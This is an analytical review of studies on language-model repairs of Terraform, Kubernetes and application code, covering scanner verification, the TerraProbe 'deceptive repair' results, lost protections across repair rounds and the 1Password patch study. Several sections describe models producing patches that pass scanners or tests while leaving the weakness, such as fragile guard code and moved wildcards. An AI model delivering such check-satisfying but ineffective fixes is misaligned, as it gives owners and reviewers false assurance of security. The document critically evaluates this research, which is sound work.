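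A fix can clear Checkov's warning and still produce a file that cannot be deployed, because Checkov does not test whether AWS or Kubernetes would accept the configuration. Alsaid and colleagues cite an earlier GPT-4 repair system that removed 84.7% of Checkov's alarms. Of its apparent successes, 20.4% either failed a check of the file's structure or did not address the actual problem.

A failed deployment is usually the error least likely to mislead, because somebody sees it. A repair can also deploy and then break the program. For example, Ghorab and colleagues recommend making a container's main filesystem read-only, which is sound advice unless the program writes temporary files there.

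### What rescanning catches

Chauhan's experiment gives the clearest measure of how often a repair fails to clear the warning. It used 70 files from Checkov's test suite, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, each chosen for a different rule. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick each tried to repair every file in three ways, for 630 runs.

The plain prompt contained an instruction to fix the security misconfiguration but did not name it. A structured prompt supplied the rule, the affected resource and its line numbers, and required an answer in JSON. The third method began with the structured prompt and returned Checkov's results to the model after each failure, for up to three attempts. A repair counted as verified if the file parsed, the target rule no longer failed and no new rule failed.

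| Verified repairs, 50 Terraform files | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | With scanner feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Every Terraform repair parsed, but at least half of the single-attempt repairs failed verification. A team that checked only for valid syntax would have accepted every repair.

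The plain-prompt figures are hard to interpret because many of the Terraform test files contain several deliberate faults, and the prompt did not indicate which one would count. Some of the "failures" may have been sound repairs of a different fault. Warnings about public exposure had the lowest plain-prompt rate, 17% across the three models, compared with 83% for missing encryption.

The structured prompt did worse on Terraform for all three models, even though it named the rule. Chauhan suggests that packing a whole file into JSON caused errors, and that pointing to one resource led models to overlook others with the same fault. The scoring also contributed, since Checkov's result applied to the whole file. In two cases, a correct repair could still fail because another resource broke the same rule.

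Scanner feedback made the largest difference. Opus fixed 17 files on its first attempt, 28 on its second and one on its third. For public exposure, the verified rate rose from 17% to 94%. But feedback occasionally hurt. Sonnet failed to fix three files in the feedback loop that it fixed with the plain prompt, overcorrecting each time after a failed attempt.

The Kubernetes files were easier to repair. Both Claude models repaired all 20 with every method, and Llama 4 Maverick repaired 45% with the plain prompt and 100% with feedback.

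Rescanning is therefore a good and easy way to catch edits to the wrong attribute. The results cannot show how many verified repairs satisfied the rule without removing the weakness, because the files came from Checkov, which was also the only tool used to verify the repairs. Checkov's maintainers write these small test files to trigger particular rules, so they may also be easier to repair than a company's real configuration.

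### Testing the TerraProbe result

*TerraProbe* (June 2026) is the most direct study of repairs that pass the scanner but leave the weakness. Alsaid and colleagues used 28 "controlled" Terraform files, each with one fault they had inserted, and 68 real-world files from public GitHub repositories. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind the current generation, each made one repair attempt per file. The prompt gave the scanner rule's ID and name and asked for a minimal patch for that finding only.

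The paper reports these results for Gemini:

| Test | Repairs that passed, of 96 |
|---|---|
| The targeted warning disappeared | 80 (83.3%) |
| No Checkov warning of any kind remained | 10 (10.4%) |
| `terraform validate` accepted the file's structure | 87 (90.6%) |
| `terraform plan` could calculate the changes to make | 38 (39.6%) |
| The plan could be compared with the original file's plan | 37 (38.5%) |

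Human reviewers then examined the 37 repairs with comparable plans. They judged all 23 controlled repairs genuine. Of the 14 real-world repairs, they judged three genuine, one invalid because the warning remained, and ten "deceptive", meaning that the repair passed the automated tests but left the weakness in place, regardless of the model's intentions. If clearing the warning is the acceptance check, 10 of the 13 accepted real-world repairs (77%) gave false assurance.

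That would be an alarming rate, but the study does not support it.

The paper's headline figures, 83.3% and 10.4%, measure different things. A file still fails the full scan if it contains any other fault, and the prompt's instructions were to leave other faults alone. A model that followed those instructions perfectly would still have produced many files with warnings.

Reviewers judged 10 of only 14 real-world repairs deceptive (71.4%), and the paper gives a 95% interval of 45% to 88%. Even that range assumes that the cases are independent and represent the other 54 real-world repairs, which were never reviewed. Nine of the ten deceptive repairs concern a single rule, whereas the 23 controlled repairs covered 23 different rules. The difference between the two groups may therefore reflect that one rule more than real-world code.

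The result also changed with the test environment. Many real-world files could not produce a plan, repaired or not, because the environment lacked software they depended on. After Alsaid and colleagues supplied the missing pieces, 45 of the 68 repairs had comparable plans instead of 14. The paper reports that, of 31 repairs reviewed under these conditions, 28 were genuine, three were invalid and none were deceptive. Since 14 and 31 add up to 45, the 31 are probably the newly comparable cases. If so, the deceptive share of all reviewed real-world repairs falls to 10 of 45, or 22%.

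The figures for the other two models are inconsistent. The paper says that 42.7% of GPT-4o's 96 repairs and 47.0% of Claude's had comparable plans, which makes 41 and 45 repairs, but its table of human reviews lists 37 for each. It also says that 80.0% of GPT-4o's nine deceptive repairs and 85.7% of Claude's eight introduced a new warning, but no whole number of repairs gives either percentage. These errors undermine the claim that the pattern is "systemic" across models. The argument for that claim is also weak, because it relies on finding no statistically significant difference between groups of 14, and a test on samples that small could easily miss a large difference.

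The most serious problem is that the paper's description of CKV2_AWS_11, the rule behind the nine repairs, does not match Checkov's index. The paper describes a rule against AWS permission policies that use the wildcard `*` to grant access to every resource, and says that the models moved the wildcard to a position where the rule no longer matched. Checkov's index lists CKV2_AWS_11 as the flow-log rule from the example above, which applies to private networks. Rearranging a permission policy would not clear it.

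The paper may give the wrong ID, in which case the models did receive warnings about wildcards, or it may describe the nine repairs incorrectly. The published text does not show which, so the nine cases can't serve as evidence that models hide wildcards from scanners. Without them, the real-world sample contains one deceptive repair, which reportedly moved a placeholder credential and left it reachable.

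Alsaid and colleagues were right to judge security intent separately from the scan, but *TerraProbe* does not establish how often the two diverge.

### When the scanner certifies its own repairs

Ye and colleagues built a system that uses Checkov to find faults in a Kubernetes file and includes the code of Checkov's rules in the model's prompt. The model can revise its repair up to five times, and the process stops once Checkov's scan is clean. On 1,000 files from popular projects, each with at least one warning, Mistral Large 2 reached a clean scan for 94.3% and GPT-4o mini for 40.2%. Mistral needed about three rounds on average.

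This is the oracle reuse that Iranmanesh and colleagues describe, with a scanner in place of an exploit. If a rule does not check for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, the scanner misses it both when it raises the warning and when it passes the repair, so running the scan again cannot expose the omission. A count of newly introduced faults cannot expose it either when it comes from the same scanner. Ye and colleagues' count for Mistral, 0.024 per file, also came from Checkov.

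Ye and colleagues also varied what the model received, and the results show how closely a clean scan depends on access to the rule.

| Information given to Mistral Large 2 | Files with a clean scan |
|---|---|
| Scan results | 88.0% |
| Scan results and the rule's documentation | 65.2% |
| Scan results and the rule's code | 90.3% |
| All three | 94.3% |

The documentation describes what a rule is for, while the code specifies exactly what will pass. Adding only the documentation lowered the score by more than 20 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that documentation can add noise and that precise technical context works better. That is reasonable if the goal is a clean scan, but the study did not measure whether the repairs met the security intent. It therefore cannot show whether the documentation made the configurations less secure or only less likely to pass Checkov.

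Alsaid and colleagues used a prompt that named the rule but not its purpose. They predict that stating the intended security property would reduce deceptive repairs, but leave the experiment to future work. Testing the prediction would require judging the repairs with something other than the scanner.

Using several scanners helps only partly. Ghorab and colleagues tested six models on 10,000 Kubernetes files containing 13,495 distinct misconfigurations. Three scanners, Datree, Snyk and kube-score, supplied the warnings. A repair counted as successful if the file matched the official Kubernetes format and the same three scanners found nothing wrong. Given only the file, the newest model, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 44.38% of cases. Naming the type of fault raised this to 89.90%, and describing it in a sentence or two raised it to 90.62%. With Kubecurity, a rule-based program that corrects formatting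 and missing fields before and after the model's edit, it reached 98.60%.

Much of Kubecurity's gain came from producing files that parse. With no information about the fault, 30.49% of GPT-5.4's outputs failed to parse, compared with 0.21% with Kubecurity. Kubecurity enforces the format of a Kubernetes file, but a correctly formatted file can still give a container too many privileges.

The paper also has inconsistencies. Its abstract gives 89.06% and 98.50% as the best results, which match the table's figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek R1, but the table gives higher figures for GPT-5.4. For five of the six models, the paper reports the same number of newly introduced faults with no information as with a full description, but a different number in the intermediate condition. This looks like a copying error, so the claim that descriptions reduce new faults is unreliable.

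A success rate over all warnings is also a poor measure of how well a model fixes the dangerous ones. Ghorab and colleagues scanned another collection of 10,000 files, in which only 1.54% of the misconfigurations were high severity and 60.19% were low. A model could fail to fix every high-severity fault in such a collection and still score above 98%. The team acknowledges that passing static checks does not guarantee that a repaired configuration is safe or behaves as before when it runs.

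A clean scan is good evidence that the weakness is gone when the rule tests almost exactly what it is meant to protect, as with `encrypted = true` on a disk. The 23 genuine repairs in *TerraProbe*'s controlled group support this. A clean scan is weaker evidence when the protection depends on several settings together, which is common for privileges and network access.

### Comparing what the change would do

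A deployment plan gives evidence that does not depend on a scanner's rules. The command `terraform plan` lists the resources Terraform would create, change or delete, and `terraform show -json` prints a saved plan in a format that software can read. Comparing the plans from before and after a repair shows what the repair changed. For the server with unencrypted disks, the comparison would show a change to the public address but none to the disks, which would contradict any claim that the repair added encryption.

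A successful plan is not enough, because a deployable configuration can still be insecure. The flow log that records only accepted traffic should produce a normal plan. The plan would list `traffic_type = "ACCEPT"`, but someone has to know that the value matters or write a test for it. Plans also need a working environment, as *TerraProbe*'s jump from 14 to 45 comparable cases shows. In Kubernetes, `kubectl diff` similarly shows how a file would change a running cluster.

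For permissions, software can also calculate what each policy allows. If a repair splits one policy statement into two and the wildcard remains in the second, the text has changed but the set of permitted requests has not. Comparing the effective permissions before and after the repair exposes this wherever the wildcard is. Vatsa and colleagues similarly used a solver to check whether two policies allowed the same requests. Alsaid and colleagues recommend AWS's Access Analyzer for this comparison.

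The paper also proposes a simpler filter, which searches the plan for permission statements that still apply to every resource. The paper says this filter catches all nine of the disputed wildcard repairs, but it bases that claim on its own table of those repairs rather than a new experiment. The filter could still be useful, but it would produce false alarms, since some AWS actions only work with a wildcard, and it would miss a policy that lists every sensitive bucket by name.

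The paper also suggests holding back any repair that leaves the file with more warnings than before. It reports new warnings in 90.0% of deceptive repairs and 43.5% of genuine controlled ones. Even if the 90.0% figure were reliable, the rule would stop more than four in ten genuine repairs.

Comparing permissions cannot show whether a disk is encrypted or a flow log records the right traffic. Each of these properties needs its own test, based on the security goal rather than copied from the scanner's condition. One test for the flow log is to attempt a connection that the network should reject, then check that the log recorded it.

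## Protections lost over repeated rounds of repair

A repair can fix the reported fault but remove a protection elsewhere in the same file. Suppose a Terraform file defines a database with `storage_encrypted = true`, and `terraform validate` rejects the file because another line refers to a firewall rule by the wrong name. The repair only needs to change that name, but in the usual repair loop the model regenerates the whole file, and it may correct the name but rewrite the database definition without the encryption line. Terraform accepts this version because the encryption setting is optional and off by default.

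The feedback in current repair loops does nothing to prevent protections from being lost between rounds. Agyekum and Santos point out that it doesn't include which checks the model's last version passed.

Models also tend to rewrite more than a repair requires. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put small faults into 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. One function needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Some of the new code validated input, so a larger edit isn't necessarily less secure, but a reviewer has to read all of it.

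Training may explain part of this habit. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) and *PreciseCoder* (2026) both found that rewarding models only for working repairs led them to fix more bugs but also to make larger edits.

### Counting what a round loses

Agyekum and Santos define a security regression by comparing consecutive rounds. Let *P*(*i*) be the set of checks that a file passes at round *i*, and *F*(*i*) the set that it fails. A check *c* has regressed if

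*c* ∈ *P*(*i*) and *c* ∈ *F*(*i* + 1)

A check can be in both the passed and failed sets in the same round, because Checkov applies it to every resource of the relevant type. In the paper's example, a file defines two storage buckets that both pass an encryption check, but one fails after the model restructures the file. The paper's inclusive count, which it calls "standard", records a regression. The strict count misses the lost encryption because it includes only checks that passed on every resource before and fail on every resource now.

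The inclusive count has the opposite weakness. It records a regression when one bucket passes and the other fails, even if the model changes neither.

| Buckets at round *i* | Buckets at round *i* + 1 | Inclusive count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | One passes, one fails | Regression | None |
| One passes, one fails | No change | Regression | None |
| Both pass | Both fail | Regression | Regression |

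Neither count includes checks that disappear because the model deleted the resource they applied to. This omission matters when the resource was itself a protection, such as a backup vault.

The study used 458 AWS requests from the IaC-Eval benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote Terraform for each request and then had up to five rounds to repair it. Each sequence of versions is a timeline, and a transition is a pair of consecutive versions that both have Checkov results. Agyekum and Santos tracked 30 checks across 5,968 timelines and 4,440 transitions from 15 configurations, which differed in prompt, randomness setting and sometimes model.

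| Regressions found | Inclusive count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines with at least one | 823 (13.8%) | 194 (3.3%) |
| Transitions with at least one | 1,103 (24.8%) | 231 (5.2%) |
| Individual regressions | 2,639 | 282 |

Agyekum and Santos defend 3.3% as the conservative rate, but their data do not establish their claim that most of the remaining cases are measurement artifacts. Those cases include both unchanged files and files in which some resources really lost protections, and the study does not separate the two. Comparing results for each check on each resource would separate most of them, although renamed resources would need matching.

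The timeline percentages also understate the risk of running a repair loop. There are fewer transitions than timelines, so at least 1,528 timelines had no pair of versions to compare for regressions. Among timelines with at least two versions, the regression rate was at least 18.5% by the inclusive count and at least 4.4% by the strict one. The transition rates are more useful for deciding whether to run another round. About one round in four caused a regression by the inclusive count, and about one in 20 by the strict one.

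In six configurations, the model also received passages retrieved from security guidance and Terraform documentation. None of the 2,226 timelines from those configurations had a strict regression. All 194 came from the other 3,742 timelines, a rate of 5.2%. Retrieval may have helped the models keep their settings, but Agyekum and Santos found that it also led the models to define more resources. A check is less likely to fail on every resource when there are more of them, which would lower the strict count without protecting anything. By the inclusive count, Mistral with retrieval had the highest rates in the study, 32.6% to 41.2%, compared with 1.9% to 4.7% for Gemini.

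### What the regressing rounds changed

A program compared the two versions in each regressing transition and assigned a cause. In 79.0% of cases, the model had restructured the file by adding, removing or renaming resources, and had lost settings from the earlier version. Small edits that flipped a check's result accounted for 15.5%. Deleted security arguments, such as the encryption line in the database example, accounted for 3.6%, or 8.2% under the strict count.

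These figures probably understate deletions. The program tested for restructuring first, so a round that restructured the file and deleted an argument counted only as restructuring. Nobody checked the program's classifications by hand.

Rounds that regressed changed an average of 140.1 lines, compared with 53.8 in other rounds. This does not prove that large edits cause the losses, since longer files have both more lines to change and more settings to lose. Rounds that fixed a syntax error also regressed more often than rounds between two valid versions (28.1% compared with 23.3%), but the difference was not significant under the strict count.

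Which protection is lost most often depends on how regressions are counted. Access control has the largest share in the inclusive count (38.5%) but only 9.2% in the strict count, where networking (42.6%) and encryption (21.6%) have the largest shares. A file often defines several roles and policies, so the same access check can pass on one and fail on another.

Of the 2,639 inclusive regressions, 36.6% reversed in a later round, usually the next one, and the rest did not reverse within the five rounds. Stopping the loop at the first regression would therefore abandon some files that later rounds would have repaired.

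Agyekum and Santos also report that 28.5% of timelines had a check that switched from pass to fail and back, or the reverse. Either sequence includes a change from pass to fail, so it is hard to see how this share can exceed the 13.8% of timelines with a regression. They do not explain the difference.

### Reporting the best score so far

Earlier studies of repair loops for infrastructure as code reported the best score reached by each round. That number cannot fall, even when the current file gets worse. The table shows the result of applying the same rule to the average scores in the Agyekum and Santos study.

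| Repair round | Files scanned | Average share of checks passed | Best average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first draft) | 2,649 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| 1 | 3,151 | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 2 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| 3 | 1,878 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 4 | 1,393 | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 1,029 | 82.6% | 83.4% |

A tool's best score across repair rounds is misleading if the tool delivers its last version instead of saving every version and delivering the highest-scoring one. Even the highest-scoring version can lack a protection that an earlier version had, if it gained two others.

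The fall in round five is weaker evidence of damage than it looks, because the average could fall without any file losing a protection. A timeline ends once its file passes every check, so successful files drop out of the average and harder ones remain. Agyekum and Santos recognise this effect in their running count of regressions, but they treat the pass rate as more reliable even though the set of files changes there too.

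They recommend stopping after round three, when the average was within 0.3 points of its peak. That is a sensible default, though it depends on their choice to ignore gains below half a point. The average is also a weak guide to any particular file, which may be finished after one round or still improving after four.

The study has other limits. Agyekum and Santos ran each configuration once, with models that are now old. The files they tested were ones those models had generated from benchmark requests, not files from working systems. Outside the retrieval configurations, the records do not show which model produced each run, and some timelines may mix rounds from separate runs. A protection that Checkov has no rule for could also disappear unnoticed. Agyekum and Santos call 3.3% an order-of-magnitude estimate.

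### Repeated edits to ordinary program code

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten secure C and Java samples and repeatedly asked GPT-4o to improve them, producing 400 versions. They report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. This figure measures growth in the number of vulnerabilities, so it can't be compared directly with the share of Terraform timelines that regressed. The paper gives the figure in its abstract but does not derive it in the body, and the baseline for a percentage increase is unclear if the samples started out secure. The prompts asked for improvements to code that had not failed a check.

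*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used 24 small Python and Java modules that already contained defences and tests. A model changed each module over ten rounds, following requests to add features, improve speed, harden security or make vaguely specified improvements. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 runs ended with more warnings from the code scanner Semgrep than they began with. The rate was lowest for requests to harden security, but still 28.6%.

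Some losses leave no trace in a scan. In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function named `validate_user_input`. The database queries still handled their inputs safely, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported a new problem, but the program no longer validated the input separately. Chen and colleagues call this latent degradation. They had Claude Opus 4.5 look for such weaknesses before and after each run, and used GPT-5-Nano to compare several safeguards:

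| Condition for accepting each edit | Runs with more serious Semgrep warnings | Runs with more latent weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| No new scanner warnings | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Tests pass and no new scanner warnings | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Both, plus locked protections and a size limit | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The scanner gate eliminated the increase in serious Semgrep warnings, yet latent degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites. Their data don't support this, because the runs with a scanner gate changed slightly less code in total than the unprotected runs (71,348 lines vs. 71,998).

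The increase may also be chance. The percentages fit 96 runs per method, so the increase would be from 12 runs to 20. Adding tests to the scanner brought the rate back to 12.5%. The experiment is better evidence that a scanner gate fails to prevent latent losses than that it causes them. All the latent figures depend on one model's judgement, although the team manually confirmed three example cases.

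Chen and colleagues found only weak correlations (0.07 to 0.16) between the amount of code changed and degradation in the GPT-4o runs. The link between edit size and regression in Terraform may therefore not hold for ordinary programs.

### Vulnerabilities added by ordinary bug fixes

A single repair can also weaken security when the request is unrelated to security. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) examined fixes for more than 20,000 GitHub issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects. They counted a new vulnerability only if at least two of three scanners flagged the same file and a manual review confirmed the finding.

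Llama 3.3 introduced 135 vulnerabilities, while the developers' own fixes for the same issues introduced 12. The 135 were spread across 131 issues, about 0.6% of the total. The prompt had Llama return complete files instead of only the changed lines, which gave it more opportunity to alter unrelated code.

On the smaller test set of 2,294 issues, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three vulnerabilities and the developers introduced two. These numbers are too small to show a difference. Three coding agents introduced two to four each. A fourth, OpenHands, introduced 44, but 35 of them came from three issues.

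One OpenHands patch shows how a fix can discard an existing protection. The Django web framework was building invalid database queries, and its developers corrected how it built them. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's query system and assembled the queries as text, inserting field names directly. This could let an attacker alter the query, which Django's system normally guards against.

In another case, the issue itself asked for stronger password hashing. Llama wrote a new hasher based on SHA-256 instead of upgrading the project's existing one, which used Argon2. SHA-256 lacks Argon2's defences against high-speed password guessing, so the patch would have weakened the protection it was supposed to improve.

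Llama's vulnerable patches changed more files than its patches overall, an average of 1.72 compared with 1.25, but contained fewer lines of generated Python. Editing several files may be riskier than writing a lot of code in one. Changing more files also gives the scanners more chances to report the same warning, which could explain some of the difference.

The counts are conservative because they exclude any finding reported by only one scanner. Shukla and colleagues and Chen and colleagues studied long sequences of edits, but agents can also introduce weaknesses while repairing security flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) attributes 30.6% of 170 confirmed silent failures by GPT-4o mini agents to new weaknesses.

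### Keeping the settings that were already right

Agyekum and Santos propose restricting the model to minimal edits, locking checks that already pass, and telling the model when a check that had passed starts to fail. They did not test these proposals, but other studies have tested parts of them.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to preserve existing code. Zhu and colleagues added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" and compared the results across 50 model settings. Excess editing, roughly the share of a function changed beyond the smallest repair, fell from 0.195 to 0.131 on average. The share of repairs that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including in a repair prompt. But the functions averaged about ten lines, and the study did not measure security. The instruction might also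 discourage hardening changes that need edits in several places.

Chen and colleagues tested locking as part of a larger system. A program searches the code for likely protections, such as functions whose names begin with `validate_`, permission checks, and functions that stand between user input and a dangerous operation. It then rejects edits that remove the most important ones. The system also runs tests and a scanner, limits the size of each edit, and gives the model lessons from rejected attempts.

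The full system had the lowest rate of latent degradation, 2.1%, but the locks may not be the only reason. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they did not report the latent rate for the reduced versions. The full system also completed only 77.1% of the requested tasks, compared with 100% without safeguards. A lock that covers only a function's name and inputs still allows the model to weaken the code inside, for example by replacing a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones.

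No study covered here isolates the effect of telling a model that a particular check used to pass and now fails. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose system gives feedback on why it rejected an edit. Adding this feedback raised the success rate of retries from 23.2% to 52.7%, and task completion from 66.2% to 77.1%. Chauhan's Terraform loop did not count a repair as verified if it made a new rule fail, but the experiment did not measure the effect of that condition.

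An acceptance check could use scan results the loop already has to compare each resource with its previous version. If a resource no longer passes a scanner rule it passed before, the acceptance check would hold back the edit until the model restores the setting or a person approves the loss. This would catch the missing database encryption, but not the deletion of `validate_user_input`, which made no scanner rule fail.

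## Code checks that stop the known attack but leave the flaw

Models often repair a vulnerability by adding a check, but whether the check protects anything depends on where it is placed. Many vulnerabilities consist of a dangerous operation, such as running a command or evaluating text as code, and one or more routes by which an attacker's data can reach it. A repair can make the operation itself safe, or it can guard a route. If it guards only the route in the bug report, the known attack stops working but the flaw remains.

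### Escaping characters in Spring AI

1Password asked two models to repair vulnerabilities in six projects, including Spring AI, a Java framework for building applications on language models. In Spring AI, user input could reach an evaluator for Spring's expression language, which can call Java code, so an attacker could run commands on the server. Both models often escaped selected characters so that the evaluator would treat them as plain text. According to 1Password, a correct fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

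An invented, simplified example shows the difference. A search service lets users filter documents by a field and a minimum value, both of which arrive as text:

```
String rule = "metadata['" + field + "'] >= " + minimum;
parser.parseExpression(rule)
      .getValue(new StandardEvaluationContext(), document);
```

The standard context lets an expression call Java classes. In the reported attack, `field` contains a single quote, which ends the quoted name early, and the evaluator runs what follows. A model might add this line at the top:

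```
field = field.replace("'", "''");
```

In this language, two single quotes in a row stand for one literal quote, so the attacker's text now stays inside the quoted name and the reported exploit fails. But `minimum` is not quoted, so an attacker can still put a Java call there.

The other repair changes the evaluator:

```
parser.parseExpression(rule)
      .getValue(SimpleEvaluationContext.forReadOnlyDataBinding().build(),
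                document);
```

This context rejects references to Java classes, so neither input can start a command. An attacker could still send `0 or true` as the minimum and see every document. To prevent that, the program would have to pass the values to the search as data instead of building an expression from them. The restricted evaluator fixes the root cause if the goal is only to prevent code execution, but not if the goal is also to keep the filter reliable.

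Some checks fix the flaw completely. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenSC, a smart card library, where a function translated a name into a number and used that number as an array index without an upper limit. The developers fixed it by adding the limit. A check immediately before a dangerous operation covers every route to it, including routes that a check at one entrance would miss.

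### Repairs that leave a way in

A proof-of-concept exploit usually demonstrates one attack path, and models tend to fix that one. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports that the models fixed the path in the exploit but overlooked similar paths elsewhere in the application, which the researchers called "tunnel vision." CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* quotes the researchers as saying that models also added "fragile guard code" that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

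Some patches replaced an allowlist with a denylist, which names what is forbidden and permits everything else. 1Password cites this change as an example of a fix that altered the application's behaviour, but it can also weaken protection, because a denylist blocks only the dangerous inputs its author thought of.

Another weak kind of check tests a property that has little to do with the danger. Bai and colleagues describe a program that built a shell command from outside input and ran it. An agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the shell call. The limit left the flaw in place because a harmful command can be only a few characters long. The patch passed the available tests because they used only harmless inputs.

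A second agent added a list of permitted commands but kept an execution mode vulnerable to injection, so an attacker may be able to append another command to a permitted one. A third agent protected file paths by comparing them as plain strings, the same kind of error as in the first plexus-utils fix.

A model can also delete the insecure code without adding a defence. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns that Separate Human* (Rashidi, 2026) gives the example of a repair that removes the weak hash function MD5 and then stores passwords as plain text. A scanner that searches for MD5 would not flag the repaired code.

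Rashidi measured how often this happens by asking open-weight models to fix 21 short programs, each with one well-known vulnerability. Rashidi checked each answer against two text patterns, one for the insecure code that had to go and one for the secure code that a correct fix should contain. In 101 of 131 repairs (77%), the insecure pattern was gone and the secure one was present. In about 21 others (16% of all repairs), the insecure pattern was gone but the secure one was missing.

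A scanner that looked only for the insecure pattern would have accepted about 122 repairs, of which about 17% lacked the expected defence. This is only a rough false-assurance rate, because text patterns can miss a valid defence written in an unusual way or count a secure function as a defence when the program uses it incorrectly.

Rashidi argues that models do best when a well-known library call can replace the insecure code, and worst when they have to add a check that the original lacked. Some of the results fit this claim. Models repaired all seven copies of a Python program that built database queries unsafely, but only two of seven with a path traversal flaw, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. They also failed in all three attempts to repair an open redirect, which sends users to an address an attacker chooses.

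Other results fit this pattern less well. For two of the three programs with weak password hashing, 43% and 57% of repairs succeeded, although a standard library replacement exists. Four of five repairs succeeded for a program that fetched any web address a user supplied, even though that repair requires a new check. The ranking is tentative because each program had only three to seven attempts.

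### Six difficult vulnerabilities

The 1Password study (August 2026, page updated in October) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on vulnerabilities in Linux, Apache ActiveMQ, Chrome, Exim, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. Each complete fix required changes in several files, functions or code paths. The researchers chose recently disclosed flaws because their fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

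Each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability across three environments and nine prompt templates. Some prompts gave wrong information about the cause or the fix. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked for the published patch, which left 6,080.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, behaviour preserved | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, behaviour changed | 20.1% |
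| Flaw not fixed | 49.3% |
| Flaw fixed, new vulnerability added | 2.3% |
| Flaw not fixed, new vulnerability added | 2.2% |

1Password combines the last three rows into its figure of 53.9%. The breakdown comes from TechRadar's *Shock horror*. The researchers had predicted a success rate above 67%. Tarre (2026) explains in *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* that they expected the models to know these open-source projects well, even if the particular flaws were new to them.

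Some of the patches in the first two rows were also unsound. Underhill puts the share of fragile patches at about 37.5%. These patches relied on defensive checks and left the underlying weakness in place. A patch can be fragile even if no one has found a way past its checks. The Spring AI patch, for example, escapes characters but keeps a dangerous evaluator that other inputs might reach. 1Password describes the evaluator only as "potentially reachable".

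Published accounts differ on how many patches were both clean and robust. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* puts the figure at 17% of all AI-generated patches. Underhill quotes the lab's head, Keith Hoodlet, as saying that about 17% of the clean fixes addressed the root cause, which would be 4% of all patches.

The first version fits the other figures, since removing a little over a third of the 26.0% leaves roughly 17%. If instead only 17% of the clean fixes were robust, the fragile ones would make up almost 22% of all patches, but 37.5% of all fixes, clean or not, is only about 17% of all patches.

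### What correct guidance changes

The August press reports and the current 1Password page give very different success rates for prompts with correct guidance.

| Guidance in the prompt | Clean fixes, current page | "Fix-success rate", August reports |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31% | 65.0% |
| None | Not given | 50.4% |
| Wrong | 15% | 15.2% |

The two figures most likely differ because the 65.0% includes fixes that changed the application's behaviour and the 31% does not. The overall averages support this. Across all prompts, 46.1% of patches fixed the flaw without adding another, which is a plausible average of 65.0%, 50.4% and 15.2%. The average for clean fixes was 26.0%. If the August rates counted clean fixes, and these three kinds of prompt covered the whole set, at least 69% of the patches would have to come from prompts with wrong guidance.

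On this reading, correct guidance helped the models close the vulnerability in about two-thirds of cases, but more than half of those fixes also changed something else.

Both columns give about 15% for wrong guidance, which could be right only if almost every fix made under wrong guidance preserved the application's behaviour. That seems unlikely. The current page may instead compare a clean-fix rate for correct guidance with a total fix rate for wrong guidance, so the fall from 65.0% to 15.2% is a safer measure of the damage than the fall from 31% to 15%.

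Wrong guidance led to worse results than no guidance. Underhill reports that the models often followed it even when evidence from running the code contradicted it. A hardening request that includes an unverified guess about the cause can therefore make the result worse. More detailed prompts raised the fix-success rate from 51.8% to 76.3% but did little to prevent new vulnerabilities.

### Objections to the 1Password figures

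The vulnerabilities were difficult by design, so 26.0% is not an estimate for ordinary patches. Clean-fix rates also varied considerably between the six.

The researchers used default tool settings, including medium effort for GPT-5.5, and limited the cost of each attempt. 1Password says that feedback after publication suggested these constraints may have limited what the tools could produce. CyberScoop adds that the study did not include newer models with stronger security capabilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

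1Password also sells security products, and the conclusion that patches need expert review suits its business. *Model-generated patches*, by the consultancy noze, raises this point but notes that the published samples let others check the claim. The released data contain all 6,480 patches, including the 400 that the researchers excluded, and the software that generated and graded them.

The most specific criticism, in flyingpenguin's blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, concerns the grading. The post is hostile, and its accusation of deliberate deception goes well beyond its evidence, but it cites figures from the August paper that affect how far to trust the results. GPT-5.5 and Claude graded their own patches and each other's, and the automated grades agreed with the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The post does not separate disagreements about whether a patch worked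 from disagreements about whether it changed behaviour.

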